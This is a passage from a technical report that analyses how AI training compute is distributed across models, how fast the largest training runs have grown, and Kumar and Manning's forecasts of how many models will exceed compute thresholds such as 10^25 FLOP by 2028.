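| Above 10^25 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Above 10^24 | 0.02 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Above 10^23 | 0.002 | 25 | 17 | 21 | 27 |

With k = 1, the formula matches the first two counts but is a third too low on the last. The data have 7 models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP and 14 between 10^23 and 10^24, where a flat distribution would have about 6 in each. A gradient between 0.8 and 0.9 fits the three counts better overall. This is at or below the bottom of the range Kumar and Manning found from the plots, even though their data probably miss more models at 10^23 than at 10^25. One year is weak evidence, but it suggests that k = 1 gives too few models at levels well below the frontier.

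The paper's counts of models by distance from the frontier roughly fit k = 1 in some years but not others. In 2023, 5 models were within half an order of magnitude of the largest training run to date, 6 were in the next half order, and 6 were in the one after that. In 2020, the counts were 3, 4 and 4. Both sets are about as flat as k = 1 implies. But the counts were 4, 15 and 8 in 2021 and 5, 11 and 6 in 2022, with the most models between a tenth and a third of the frontier.

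The number of models near the frontier also depends on the reference point. In 2023, 11 models were within an order of magnitude of the frontier, while the formula gives 2.3/0.37, or about 6. The formula compares models with the largest run of the whole year, Gemini Ultra, which Google announced only in December. The count of 11 compares them with the largest run to date, which was smaller for most of the year, so more models had at least a tenth of its compute. Counts of near-frontier models should be reported with the reference point used.

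### What "heavy-tailed" means here

Epoch AI describes the distribution of training compute as heavy-tailed, with few models at the frontier and many smaller ones. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of a very large value falls more slowly than an exponential curve. City populations and personal fortunes are common examples. The term is reasonable for training compute, but the comparison with cities can mislead.

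Many heavy-tailed quantities approximately follow a power law, in which the number of items at size x is proportional to x^(−α) for some exponent α. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* estimates α for twelve quantities, from word frequencies to the intensity of wars, with values from 1.80 to 3.51. US city populations have an exponent of 2.30, so each tenfold range of population contains about one-twentieth as many cities as the range below it. The count formula for AI models is also a power law, but its exponent is 2 − k, or about 1, so each tenfold range of compute contains about the same number of models.

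If the exponent α is 2, every order of magnitude contributes the same total, because a tenfold increase in size makes up for a tenfold drop in number. Below 2, the largest items dominate, and Newman shows that nearly all of the total can lie in the tail. AI models have an exponent of 1, so compute is extremely concentrated even though large models aren't especially rare compared with smaller ones.

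Suppose a year's models are spread evenly, on a log scale, over four orders of magnitude of training compute. A quarter of them are then near the frontier, meaning within a factor of ten of the largest run, and they use 90% of the total compute. The median model uses 1% as much compute as the largest run, but the mean is 11% because the top quarter raises it. If compute were instead distributed like city populations, only a tiny fraction of models would be near the frontier.

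The fitted line also doesn't predict how large the next run might be, because x measures each run relative to that year's largest and so can't exceed 1. With earthquakes and wars, by contrast, part of the usual concern about heavy tails is that the next one could be far worse than any on record. The distribution here needs its limit at 1, because a power law with an exponent of 1 or less is possible only if it is cut off at the top (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007, *Power-law distributions in empirical data*).

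When k is 1 or less, the number of models grows without limit as smaller models are included. Each further order of magnitude down in size adds at least 2.3/L models, although the compute they use quickly becomes negligible. The question "How many AI models were trained in 2023?" therefore has no useful answer without a minimum size.

A more familiar way to describe concentration is the Lorenz curve, which economists use for income and wealth. It shows the share of the total that belongs to the top 1%, 10% or any other fraction of the population. Newman calculates that with an exponent of 2.1, the richest 20% of people would have about 86% of the wealth. For AI models, the fraction on the horizontal axis depends on how many small models the database includes. The four largest runs in the toy year are the top 9% of 44 models, but adding thirty more small runs would make them the top 5% of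 74 while barely changing their share of the compute. Kumar and Manning avoid this problem by putting model size on the horizontal axis.

### Epoch AI's histogram

Epoch AI uses a histogram of past models instead of assuming a formula. The histogram covers notable models from 2010 to 2024 and shows each model's compute relative to the largest run. Training compute grew so much over those years that the raw figures can't be compared directly, so Epoch AI fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute over time and measures how far each model is above or below the line at its date. It then shifts these distances so that the largest run is at 1.

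A histogram counts models, whereas the cumulative share plot adds up compute. The histogram can therefore have any shape, including bulges like those of 2021 and 2022, and gives a count without going through L. Pooling fifteen years also gives it many more models than any single year has, but it mixes years that may have been quite different. Epoch AI found no clear trend in the shape over time but large differences between individual years. Using the 2010 distribution instead of the 2017 one can change a predicted count by up to a factor of two.

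The choice of zero point creates another difference. If 1 represents the run furthest above the trend in the whole period, the largest run of an ordinary year is below 1, so the pooled histogram will have fewer models near the top than a single year's histogram does. Epoch AI treats the number of near-frontier models as a separate input and reshapes the top of the histogram to match it, which should remove most of this effect.

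Histograms also depend on the width of their bins. Newman recommends logarithmic bins, each a fixed multiple wider than the last, because equal-width bins leave too few items in each bin at the top. A cumulative plot needs no bins and uses every data point, which is an advantage when there are only a few dozen models a year.

The two methods start from different assumptions but give similar results for how L relates to the number of near-frontier models. In Epoch AI's median scenario, all models together use about five times as much compute as the largest run, so L is about 0.2. The scenario has 11 near-frontier models in 2030, and the formula gives 2.3/0.2, or 11.5.

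### How much to trust a straight line

Many distributions look straight on logarithmic axes, so Clauset and colleagues warn that a straight line is necessary for a power law but far from sufficient. A log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic axis, can look like a power law over many orders of magnitude, and small samples from distributions that are nothing like a power law can too. Neighboring points on a cumulative plot are also strongly correlated, because each running total includes the one before it, so the curve looks smooth whatever the data are like. Clauset and colleagues therefore give little weight to a high r², the usual measure of how closely points follow a line.

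"Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data" recommends estimating the exponent by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed data most probable. It then recommends testing whether the data could plausibly have come from that power law, and comparing the power law with alternatives such as the log-normal. The paper applied this procedure to 24 data sets that people had thought might follow power laws. Only one, the frequency of words, earned the top rating, which required a good fit and no plausible alternative. A year of AI models, with around 40 data points, would be unlikely to earn that rating.

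Kumar and Manning's method only partly avoids choosing a standard distribution. It leaves open where models fall within a class, but once k and L are fixed, the formula gives the average number of models in each class, which implies a power law from one class to the next. Kumar and Manning say it is unclear which standard distribution, if any, fits the historical data, and they present their method as a way of not having to choose one.

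A forecaster often doesn't need to know whether the distribution is a power law or a log-normal. Clauset and colleagues point out that some questions depend only on the tail being heavy, not on its exact form. If the line predicts the right number of models in the range where there are data, it makes little difference whether a log-normal would have done equally well. The distinction becomes important when someone extends the line to smaller models than the data cover, since a log-normal eventually turns down while a power law with k below 1 keeps rising.

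Small samples also make estimates of k less precise. The 296 models from 2017 to 2023 average 42 a year. If 42 models are spread evenly over four orders of magnitude, the maximum likelihood estimate of k has a standard error of about 0.06. (The standard error is 1/(s × √n), where n is the number of models and s, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of their sizes, is 2.66.) Values spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1 also have a standard deviation of about 0.06. The yearly differences in k could therefore be sampling noise around a constant value, so they don't show that concentration changed.

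### Missing small models make k too high

Missing small models are a more serious problem than noise because they bias k upward. The notable models data cover small models much less well than large ones. Leaving out small models lowers the left end of the cumulative plot while the right end stays fixed at (1, 1), so the line becomes steeper. Adding the thirty extra small runs to the toy year raises the share of compute at or below 0.3 units from 3.9% to 7.6% and lowers k from about 0.54 to 0.45.

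Fitting on logarithmic axes makes the bias worse. In an ordinary least-squares fit through (1, 1), a point's influence on the slope grows with the square of its distance from that corner. A point four orders of magnitude below the largest run has 16 times the influence of a point one order below. The models with the poorest coverage therefore have the greatest effect on the estimate of how concentrated compute is, even though together they use about a ten-thousandth of the compute. Fitting only the top two or three orders of magnitude would reduce the problem but would leave fewer models to fit.

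Suppose the database includes nearly all the largest models, and the fraction it includes falls by a factor of 10^d with each order of magnitude below them. The gradient in the data is then the true gradient plus d, because the count in the data is the true count times x^d and multiplying powers of x adds their exponents. If coverage halves with each order of magnitude, d is 0.30, and a measured k of 1.0 corresponds to a true k of 0.7.

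The fourfold shortfall that Epoch AI found two to three orders of magnitude below the frontier gives a rough estimate of d. Using the midpoint of 2.5 orders, d is about 0.24, which would reduce a measured gradient of 1.0 to 0.76. This assumes that coverage fell with distance below the frontier in the same way from 2017 to 2023 as in 2025, and that it falls at a steady rate. Neither is certain, and coverage near the frontier is probably better than a steady decline implies. The result is still close to the 0.8 to 0.9 that fits the 2023 counts, although those counts also come from incomplete data.

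Kumar and Manning know about this bias. They kept k between 0.9 and 1.1 in their main forecast because they had no clear basis for choosing a correction. They also ran two alternatives, with k between 0.7 and 0.9 and between 0.5 and 0.7. The estimate of 0.76 is in the 0.7 to 0.9 range. At L = 0.2, k = 0.76 and k = 1 both give 12 models within one order of magnitude of the largest run, but k = 0.76 gives 35 models between two and three orders of magnitude below it, compared with 12 for k = 1.

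## Measuring how fast the distribution moves and changes shape

The distribution of training compute can change from year to year in two ways. It moves when runs at every level grow by the same factor, and it changes shape when more or fewer runs are close to the largest. If every run in the toy year grew fivefold, the distribution would move up by 0.7 orders of magnitude, but the largest model share, L, would stay at 0.44 and the number of near-frontier models would stay at three. If instead another developer trained a second model of 100 units, the largest run would stay the same size, but L would fall to 0.30.

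Both kinds of change affect how many models exceed a fixed level. When the allocation gradient is 1, the number of models in a year above a level c is ln(M/c)/L, where M is the compute of the largest run. If M grows fivefold from one year to the next and L stays at 0.2, about 8 more models exceed c in the second year. If L halves and M stays the same, the number doubles.

### Fitting a growth rate

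Researchers usually measure movement with a log-linear regression. They plot the logarithm of each model's training compute, C, against its release date, t, and fit a straight line:

log C = a + b × t

The fitted values of a and b minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. With base-10 logarithms and t in years, the slope b is the number of orders of magnitude gained per year, so compute grows by a factor of 10^b each year. Epoch AI's slope for frontier language models is 0.7, which gives a factor of 5 per year, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

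The rate depends heavily on which models go into the regression. These are the main published rates:

| What the rate measures | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models in the top five at release | Since 2020 | 5× | 4–6× | Epoch AI |
| Notable models | Since 2010 | 4.3× | | Our World in Data |
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× | Epoch AI |
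| Models in the top ten at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× | Epoch AI |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× | Epoch AI |
| Total compute of all models released in a year | 2017 to 2023 | 6.3× | | Kumar and Manning |

The 9.5× rate is so high because language models started out small. They caught up with the largest AI models of other kinds around 2020, when GPT-3 came out, and growth among the ten largest language models then slowed to about 5× a year. A forecaster who extended the 9.5× rate would be assuming that catch-up growth could continue after language models had caught up.

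The growth rate for notable models describes a typical model, since the regression gives small and large models equal weight. Growth looks faster than it is if the data is missing small models from recent years, and slower if it is missing large ones.

Total compute equals the largest run's compute, M, divided by its share of the total, L, so total compute grows faster than the largest run whenever L falls. In Kumar and Manning's figures, the largest run grew from 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, or 5.5× a year. L fell from 0.46 to 0.37 over the same period, so total compute grew by 5.9× a year.

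Small differences between rates add up over a few years, as this table shows:

| Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3× | 1.6 years | 1,500-fold |
| 5× | 1.4 years | 3,100-fold |
| 6.3× | 1.3 years | 9,900-fold |

The time in years to grow by any factor is the logarithm of that factor divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If the frontier grows 5× a year, today's largest run will be one order of magnitude below it after about 1.4 years and two orders below it after about 2.9 years.

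### One straight line or a bend

A single growth rate summarizes the data well only if the points follow a straight line. In 2024, Epoch AI compared a straight line with one that bends at some date, using 1,000 random resamples of the data. For models in the top ten at release, the bent line fit better in every resample, and growth in these models' compute slowed to about 4.2× a year around 2018. For all notable models, the bent line fit better in fewer than half of the resamples.

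The size of that slowdown depends on whether the data include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go-playing systems. Both used far more compute than other models of their time, mostly to simulate games. Including them lowers the growth rate after 2018 from 4.2× to 3.3×. Epoch AI left them out as outliers, as did Kumar and Manning.

Short periods give very uncertain growth rates, even with data on many models. Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of notable models grew 4.4× a year between February 2022 and May 2024, with a 90% interval from 1.5× to 11.8×.

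### The record runs

The largest runs are a more direct test of the trend. This table lists GPT-3 and the main records since, but omits several between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The last two columns are calculated from the estimates and the months of release.

| Run | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth since the run above | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | | |
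| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 70× | 4.5× |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 2.4× | 3.2× |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 9.2× | 6.7× |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.1× | 1.2× |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 | 1.9× | 1.7× |

The frontier moves in jumps. No model from 2024 with a known compute figure exceeded Gemini Ultra, and then Grok 3 used nine times as much compute as Gemini Ultra. The frontier grew almost exactly 5× a year from GPT-4 to Grok 3, but only about 1.6× a year over the 19 months from Grok 3 to Astra. If it had kept growing at 5× a year, the largest run would have reached 5.9 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, six times the estimate for Astra. At that rate, the frontier would have passed Astra's level in mid-2025, about 14 months before Astra.

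Errors in the estimates could account for some of this gap. If the figures for Grok 3 and Astra are both "Confident" (within a factor of 3) and their errors are independent, the ratio between them is uncertain by a factor of about 4.7. The 90% interval for growth since Grok 3 then runs from a decline to 4.2× a year, which just excludes 5×. If Astra's figure is only "Likely" (within a factor of 10), the interval extends to about 8× and includes 5×. The estimated slowdown is large, but two figures this uncertain aren't enough to determine its true size.

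A regression over many years can easily miss a recent slowdown. Suppose compute grows 5× a year for five years and then 1.6× a year for 19 months, with models spread evenly over the whole period. A straight line fitted to all of them has a slope of 4.2× a year, which is still inside Epoch AI's interval of 4–6×. The 5× on Epoch AI's dashboard in November 2026 is compatible with much slower growth since early 2025, so forecasters should check the latest records as well as the fitted rate.

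### Why the records have slowed

Part of the explanation may be that Grok 3 was unusually large for its time. It was close to the trend in records, a line rising 5× a year from GPT-4, but far ahead of its contemporaries. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released the same month, at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a seventh of Grok 3's figure. Measuring from Grok 3 therefore makes growth across the industry look slower than it was. The GPT-4.5 figure is uncertain, though. In September 2025, Epoch AI put the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million and used $200 million for GPT-4.5 as an illustration. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, $200 million would have paid for about 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

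A more important reason is that developers found a way to improve their models with less compute. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and in post-training, developers improve its behavior and its ability to solve problems. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Around September 2024, new techniques for training reasoning models made extra post-training much more useful. Epoch AI roughly estimates that they let developers reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million on pretraining and the same amount on post-training, cutting the total by almost 90%.

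Epoch AI argues that OpenAI could have used the new techniques on a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that this would have taken too many experiments and too much time when Anthropic's models were already better at coding. OpenAI instead did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model, which it released as GPT-5 in August 2025. Its total spending on research and development compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the slower growth in final training runs did not mean that OpenAI was using less compute overall.

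This saving can't hold back compute growth indefinitely. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would equal pretraining after eight months, and scaling it further would then take about as much additional compute as scaling pretraining. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, and it did. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run ever. Epoch AI also suggested that growth might return to its old trend, but this hasn't yet happened in the known records. OpenAI's largest runs grew by about 3× a year from GPT-4 to Astra.

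Chips were also scarce. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them. OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. Josh You expected no pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. The estimate for Astra is just below that level, which is consistent with this forecast.

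### Could a larger run be missing?

The slowdown could also be smaller than it appears, because many of the newest leading models have no compute estimate. The 5× trend would have held if one of them had used about 5.9 × 10^27 FLOP. At the H100's 16-bit speed and 40% utilization, that would take nearly four months on all of Colossus 2, which has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A run of that size is physically possible, but a company is unlikely to have finished one in time for a release by September 2026 without outsiders noticing.

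Recent evidence from Anthropic also suggests that some missing figures are small. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and often much less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish clarified that this includes post-training.

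"Most" allows exceptions, and in a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov argues that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more. He works with a guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0, but even if that is right, Fable 5.0 used only a third as much compute as Astra. The runs without estimates probably include many below the record and perhaps one or two above it, but they are unlikely to include a sixfold increase.

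OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published how their models' pretraining loss has changed over time, but these curves can't replace compute figures. Loss falls when a developer improves its data or methods as well as when it uses more compute. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss also doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the main part of post-training.

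### What limits the rate

The compute of the largest run can grow through more chips, faster chips or longer training. According to Epoch AI, training costs have grown by 3.5× a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 1.49× a year since 2023. Together these give growth of 5.2× a year, which fits the 5× trend well.

The number of chips seems to have grown little between Grok 3 and Astra. Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models* bases its figure for Grok 3 on a cluster of 100,000 H100s. OpenAI trained Astra on slightly more than 100,000 of Nvidia's newer, faster Grace Blackwell chips. Most of the twofold increase in compute could therefore have come from faster chips. PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 chips online next. A training run on all of them would use about 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP if the chip type, efficiency and duration were the same as Astra's.

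Training time can't keep growing for long. Epoch AI found that it grew by about 1.4× a year across 38 frontier language models released after 2020. Chips and methods keep improving, so a developer that starts later can eventually get a better result than one still training with older ones. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that frontier runs will reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If training time then stops growing and nothing else changes, growth in training compute of 5× a year would fall to 3.6×.

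The supply of chips sets a tighter limit. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by 2.5× a year, down from about 6× in 2023. If the largest run keeps using the same share of the world's chips, its compute can grow by about 2.5× a year, or 3.5× while training time is also growing. Growth of 5× would require that share to rise by about 40% a year while training time is growing, and to double every year once it stops. A developer can raise its share for a while by moving chips from other uses or other companies, but not indefinitely. For the next few years, growth of 2.5× to 3.5× a year is therefore easier to justify from chip supply than 5×. That range is still well above the 1.6× a year of the latest records, so growth could speed up again without returning to the old trend.

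### How the largest model share has changed

The simplest measure of shape is L. Kumar and Manning give enough information to find it for five years:

| Year | Largest run in the data | L |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | ResNet-101 | 78% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 46% |
| 2022 | Minerva 540B | 15% |
| 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 37% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 10% |

They treat 2018 as an outlier and warn that their 2024 data are incomplete. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP provides a check on the 2024 figure, although not a fully independent one, because many of the compute estimates are the same. The list has 14 models from 2024 with estimates:

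| Models from 2024 | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 each |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 each |
| Grok-2 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 × 10^25 each |
| GLM-4 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Metabrain, Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 each |
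| Inflection-2.5 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Total | 3.18 × 10^26 |

The largest run's share of this total is 12%. The list leaves out smaller models. With a gradient of 1, models below 10^25 FLOP would account for 26% of the year's compute, and including them would bring L down to about 9%. The list also has no compute figure for o1, Sora and Veo 2. If each was a separate run as large as GPT-4o, L would be between 6% and 7%. If Sora alone had used 10^26 FLOP, it would be the largest run of the year, with 24% of the listed total. The estimate of 10% is reasonable as long as none of the three was much larger than GPT-4o.

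Some of the changes in L are too large to be explained by an error in one estimate. If GPT-4o had used three times as much compute as estimated, its share of the listed total would be 29%, still far below GPT-3's 46% in 2020. The rise between 2022 and 2023 is less certain. If Gemini Ultra had used a third as much compute as estimated, it would have used less than GPT-4, and L for 2023 would be about 21%, much closer to 2022's 15%.

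The largest model's share of compute was low in 2024 but rose in the first half of 2025. Epoch AI's list has compute estimates for six models released in that half-year, totaling 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 3 accounts for 60% of the total. Five others (GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Veo 3) have no estimate. Even if each of them used 10^26 FLOP, Grok 3's share would be 36%. It would be close to the 2024 level only if Grok 3's compute was also much lower than estimated.

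L therefore shows large swings but no clear trend. The timing of record runs probably explains much of the swings. L falls when a year passes without a new record, as in 2024, because other developers catch up, and it rises when one developer makes a large jump. A forecaster who extended the fall from 2020 to 2024 would have predicted an even lower L for 2025, but Grok 3 raised it.

### Growth in the number of near-frontier models

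Epoch AI's 2025 forecast report measures the distribution's shape by counting models instead of adding up compute. Since 2010, the number of notable models with known compute has grown by about 18% a year, and the number of near-frontier models by about 11%. At these rates, the first group grows tenfold over 14 years and the second grows fourfold.

Compute can seem to be getting both less and more concentrated. The number of models near the frontier has grown, so the largest run should have a smaller share of the compute. But the number further below it has grown faster, so near-frontier models are a shrinking fraction of all notable models.

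Epoch AI calls the near-frontier trend weak and says that the historical median of three models a year would also be a reasonable prediction for any given year. Kumar and Manning found 7 models within an order of magnitude of the largest run to date in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. The trend is hard to see in counts this small because growth of 11% adds only about one model a year to a count of 11, while random variation is about three in either direction. The increase from 7 to 19 is probably too large to be random, but the fall from 19 to 11 could be random.

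A single run can also change which models count as near-frontier. Before Grok 3, the boundary was a tenth of Gemini Ultra's compute, or 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and all 14 of the 2024 models in the table were above it. Grok 3 raised the boundary to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which put all 14 below it, even though the number of companies able to train at their level had not changed.

Astra has since raised the boundary to 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish's account implies that many of the 2026 Claude models fall below it, including some that were among the most capable at release. So the number of models near the frontier in compute no longer reliably indicates how many are near it in capability.

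## Forecasting the count from total compute

Forecasters can estimate the number of models above any level from how fast training compute is growing and how concentrated it is. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning did this for each year to 2028. They projected the total compute used for AI, assigned part of it to training released models, and divided that part among individual runs. Their median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% interval: 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 FLOP (90% interval: 45 to 148).

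### How the method works

Total compute grows by about 4.1× a year in the forecast. This is a weighted average of two rates. The training compute of released models grew 6.3× a year from 2017 to 2023, while Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, projected growth of 3.4× a year through 2027. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's rate three times as much weight:

0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3 ≈ 4.1

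They then assigned 40% of total compute to training released models, falling to 30% in the later years. The rest goes to other uses, such as experiments and answering users' queries. While the share is constant, training compute grows 4.1× a year, as total compute does. It rises from 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023 to about 9.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026.

The next step is to set the size of the largest run, which is a fraction L of the year's training compute. For 2024, Kumar and Manning chose L so that the largest run matched GPT-4o. For later years, they drew L from a lognormal distribution limited to between 0.05 and 0.5, which favors low values more than a uniform distribution would. If L is 0.158, the geometric mean of those limits, the largest run of 2026 uses 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

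The allocation gradient, k, then divides the compute among size classes. Kumar and Manning drew k uniformly from 0.9 to 1.1. With k = 1, models between 1.5 × 10^26 and 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP get 90% of the 2026 total, or 8.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The simulation draws models of random size from this range until they use up that compute. Their average size is about 5.9 × 10^26 FLOP, so the class contains about 15 models. The class below has a tenth of the compute and its models are a tenth of the size, so it also contains about 15.

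Kumar and Manning ran the simulation 1,000 times, each time counting the models above each level and adding those from earlier years. The 90% intervals come from the spread of the results. L, k and the individual models are drawn at random in each run, but growth and the training share stay the same, so the intervals leave out uncertainty about how much compute there will be and how much of it developers will use for released models.

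### Growth with the square of time

The simulation's results are easy to approximate by hand with the count formula for k = 1, ln(M/c)/L, where M is the largest run and c is the level. If M grows by a factor g each year, ln M rises by ln g, so

increase in the number of new models from one year to the next = ln(g)/L

With g = 4.1 and L = 0.158, the number of new models above the level rises by about 9 each year. The table applies the formula to 10^25 FLOP and compares the result with the yearly increases in Kumar and Manning's median forecast. It assumes the training share falls from 40% to 30% in 2027, which slows growth that year.

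| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Largest run (FLOP) | New models, formula | New models, paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.3 × 10^27 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 23 | 22 |
| 2026 | 9.5 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 32 | 32 |
| 2027 | 2.9 × 10^28 | 4.6 × 10^27 | 39 | 40 |
| 2028 | 1.2 × 10^29 | 1.9 × 10^28 | 48 | 48 |

The close match suggests that the forecast starts from the 2023 training total and that the simulation adds little to the formula except the intervals.

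If the yearly number of new models rises by a constant amount d, the total after t years is

N + n × t + (d/2) × t × (t − 1)

where N is the total at the start and n is the number of new models in the first year. The last term grows with the square of t, so it eventually dominates. The reason is that, with k = 1, every order of magnitude contains the same number of models. Exponential growth in compute adds a constant number of orders of magnitude each year between the fixed level and the frontier, and each year's new models fill a wider range than the last.

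In the workshop version of their paper, Kumar and Manning describe this growth as faster than linear but slower than exponential. The median total above 10^25 FLOP rises by 71% in 2026 (from 45 to 77 models), 52% in 2027 and 41% in 2028. If it kept growing at the 2026 percentage rate, it would reach about 225 models by the end of 2028 instead of 165.

This result depends on k being close to 1. If k is lower, each order of magnitude contains more models than the one above it, and the count includes a term that grows by a factor of g^(1−k) each year. That factor is 1.33 for k = 0.8 and 1.76 for k = 0.6, so growth far below the frontier is eventually exponential. Kumar and Manning's own run with k between 0.5 and 0.7 shows this pattern, with the median total above 10^25 FLOP rising by 30, 57, 93 and 160 in successive years. The evidence on missing small models in the section on concentration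 suggests that the true k is around 0.8, so a forecast that grows with the square of time may be too low for levels far below the frontier.

### How much the inputs matter

Kumar and Manning reran the forecast with different inputs. The table gives the median number of models by the end of 2028, with 90% intervals in brackets. The baseline figure for 10^27 FLOP comes from interpolating between the runs with 3.7× and 4.4× growth.

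| Run | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (4.1× growth) | 165 [103–306] | 81 [45–148] | about 25 [9–50] |
| L drawn from a uniform distribution | 137 [88–287] | 68 [39–142] | 26 [12–51] |
| k between 0.5 and 0.7 | 359 [205–637] | 113 [63–196] | 26 [12–52] |
| 3.7× growth | 150 [88–268] | 64 [34–123] | 15 [2–37] |
| 4.4× growth | 178 [106–305] | 87 [50–152] | 30 [13–57] |
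| 4.9× growth | 195 [115–363] | 101 [58–189] | 41 [21–77] |
| 70–90% of compute for training | 221 [132–380] | 105 [59–183] | 40 [20–77] |

In the three growth rates other than the baseline, the historical rate has weights of a tenth, a third and a half. The paper's caption for the slowest run reverses the two weights, listing nine tenths for the historical rate of 6.3×. That weight would have produced the highest counts of the set, not the lowest.

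The growth rate matters more for levels near the frontier. Raising it from 3.7× to 4.9× a year increases the median forecast of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP by 30%, but nearly triples the median for 10^27. The largest runs passed 10^25 FLOP in 2023, but in these forecasts they don't pass 10^27 until 2026 or 2027, so with faster growth developers reach that level sooner and have more time to train models above it.

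The allocation gradient, k, has the opposite pattern. Lowering it to between 0.5 and 0.7 more than doubles the count above 10^25 FLOP but barely affects the count above 10^27. In the baseline, the largest run of 2028 uses more than 1,000 times 10^25 FLOP, and k mainly affects how many models are that much smaller than the largest run.

At low levels, a smaller L gives a much higher count. With the baseline's total compute for 2028, L = 0.05 gives 128 new models above 10^25 FLOP and L = 0.5 gives 17. A low L makes the largest run smaller but leaves compute for many more runs close to its size. The effect reverses at very high levels. Above 10^28 FLOP, L = 0.5 gives about four models, while L = 0.05 gives none because the largest run is only 6 × 10^27. Differentiating the formula shows that lowering L raises the count only when the largest run is more than e (about 2.7) times the level. This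 is why the uniform distribution, which tends to give a higher L, lowers the forecast for 10^25 but hardly changes the one for 10^27.

### The missing result for k between 0.7 and 0.9

The paper also includes a table of results for k between 0.7 and 0.9, but every cell matches the table for a training share of 70–90%. The two runs changed different inputs, so at least one table is wrong.

The numbers almost certainly belong to the run with the higher training share. They include a median of 46 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, compared with about 23 in the baseline. Four of those models date from 2023, so the number of new ones rises from 19 to 42. Raising the training share from 40% to 90% multiplies training compute by 2.25. Because the method fixes the largest training run of 2024 at GPT-4o's size, all the extra compute goes into more models, which would raise the number of new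 ones from 19 to about 43. Lowering k would have had little effect in 2024, when 10^25 FLOP was less than one order of magnitude below the largest training run. The run with k between 0.5 and 0.7 gives a slightly lower count for that year, 19.

The result is therefore missing for k between 0.7 and 0.9, which is probably the most realistic range. Kumar and Manning had not posted a corrected version by January 2026. With k = 0.8 and the other inputs unchanged, the formula gives about 240 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. This may be slightly too high, because at k = 0.6 the formula gives nearly 400 models, while the simulation gave 359. Anyone who uses the baseline forecast of 165 for staffing or policy should allow for a central figure closer to 240.

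### The test on 2020–2023

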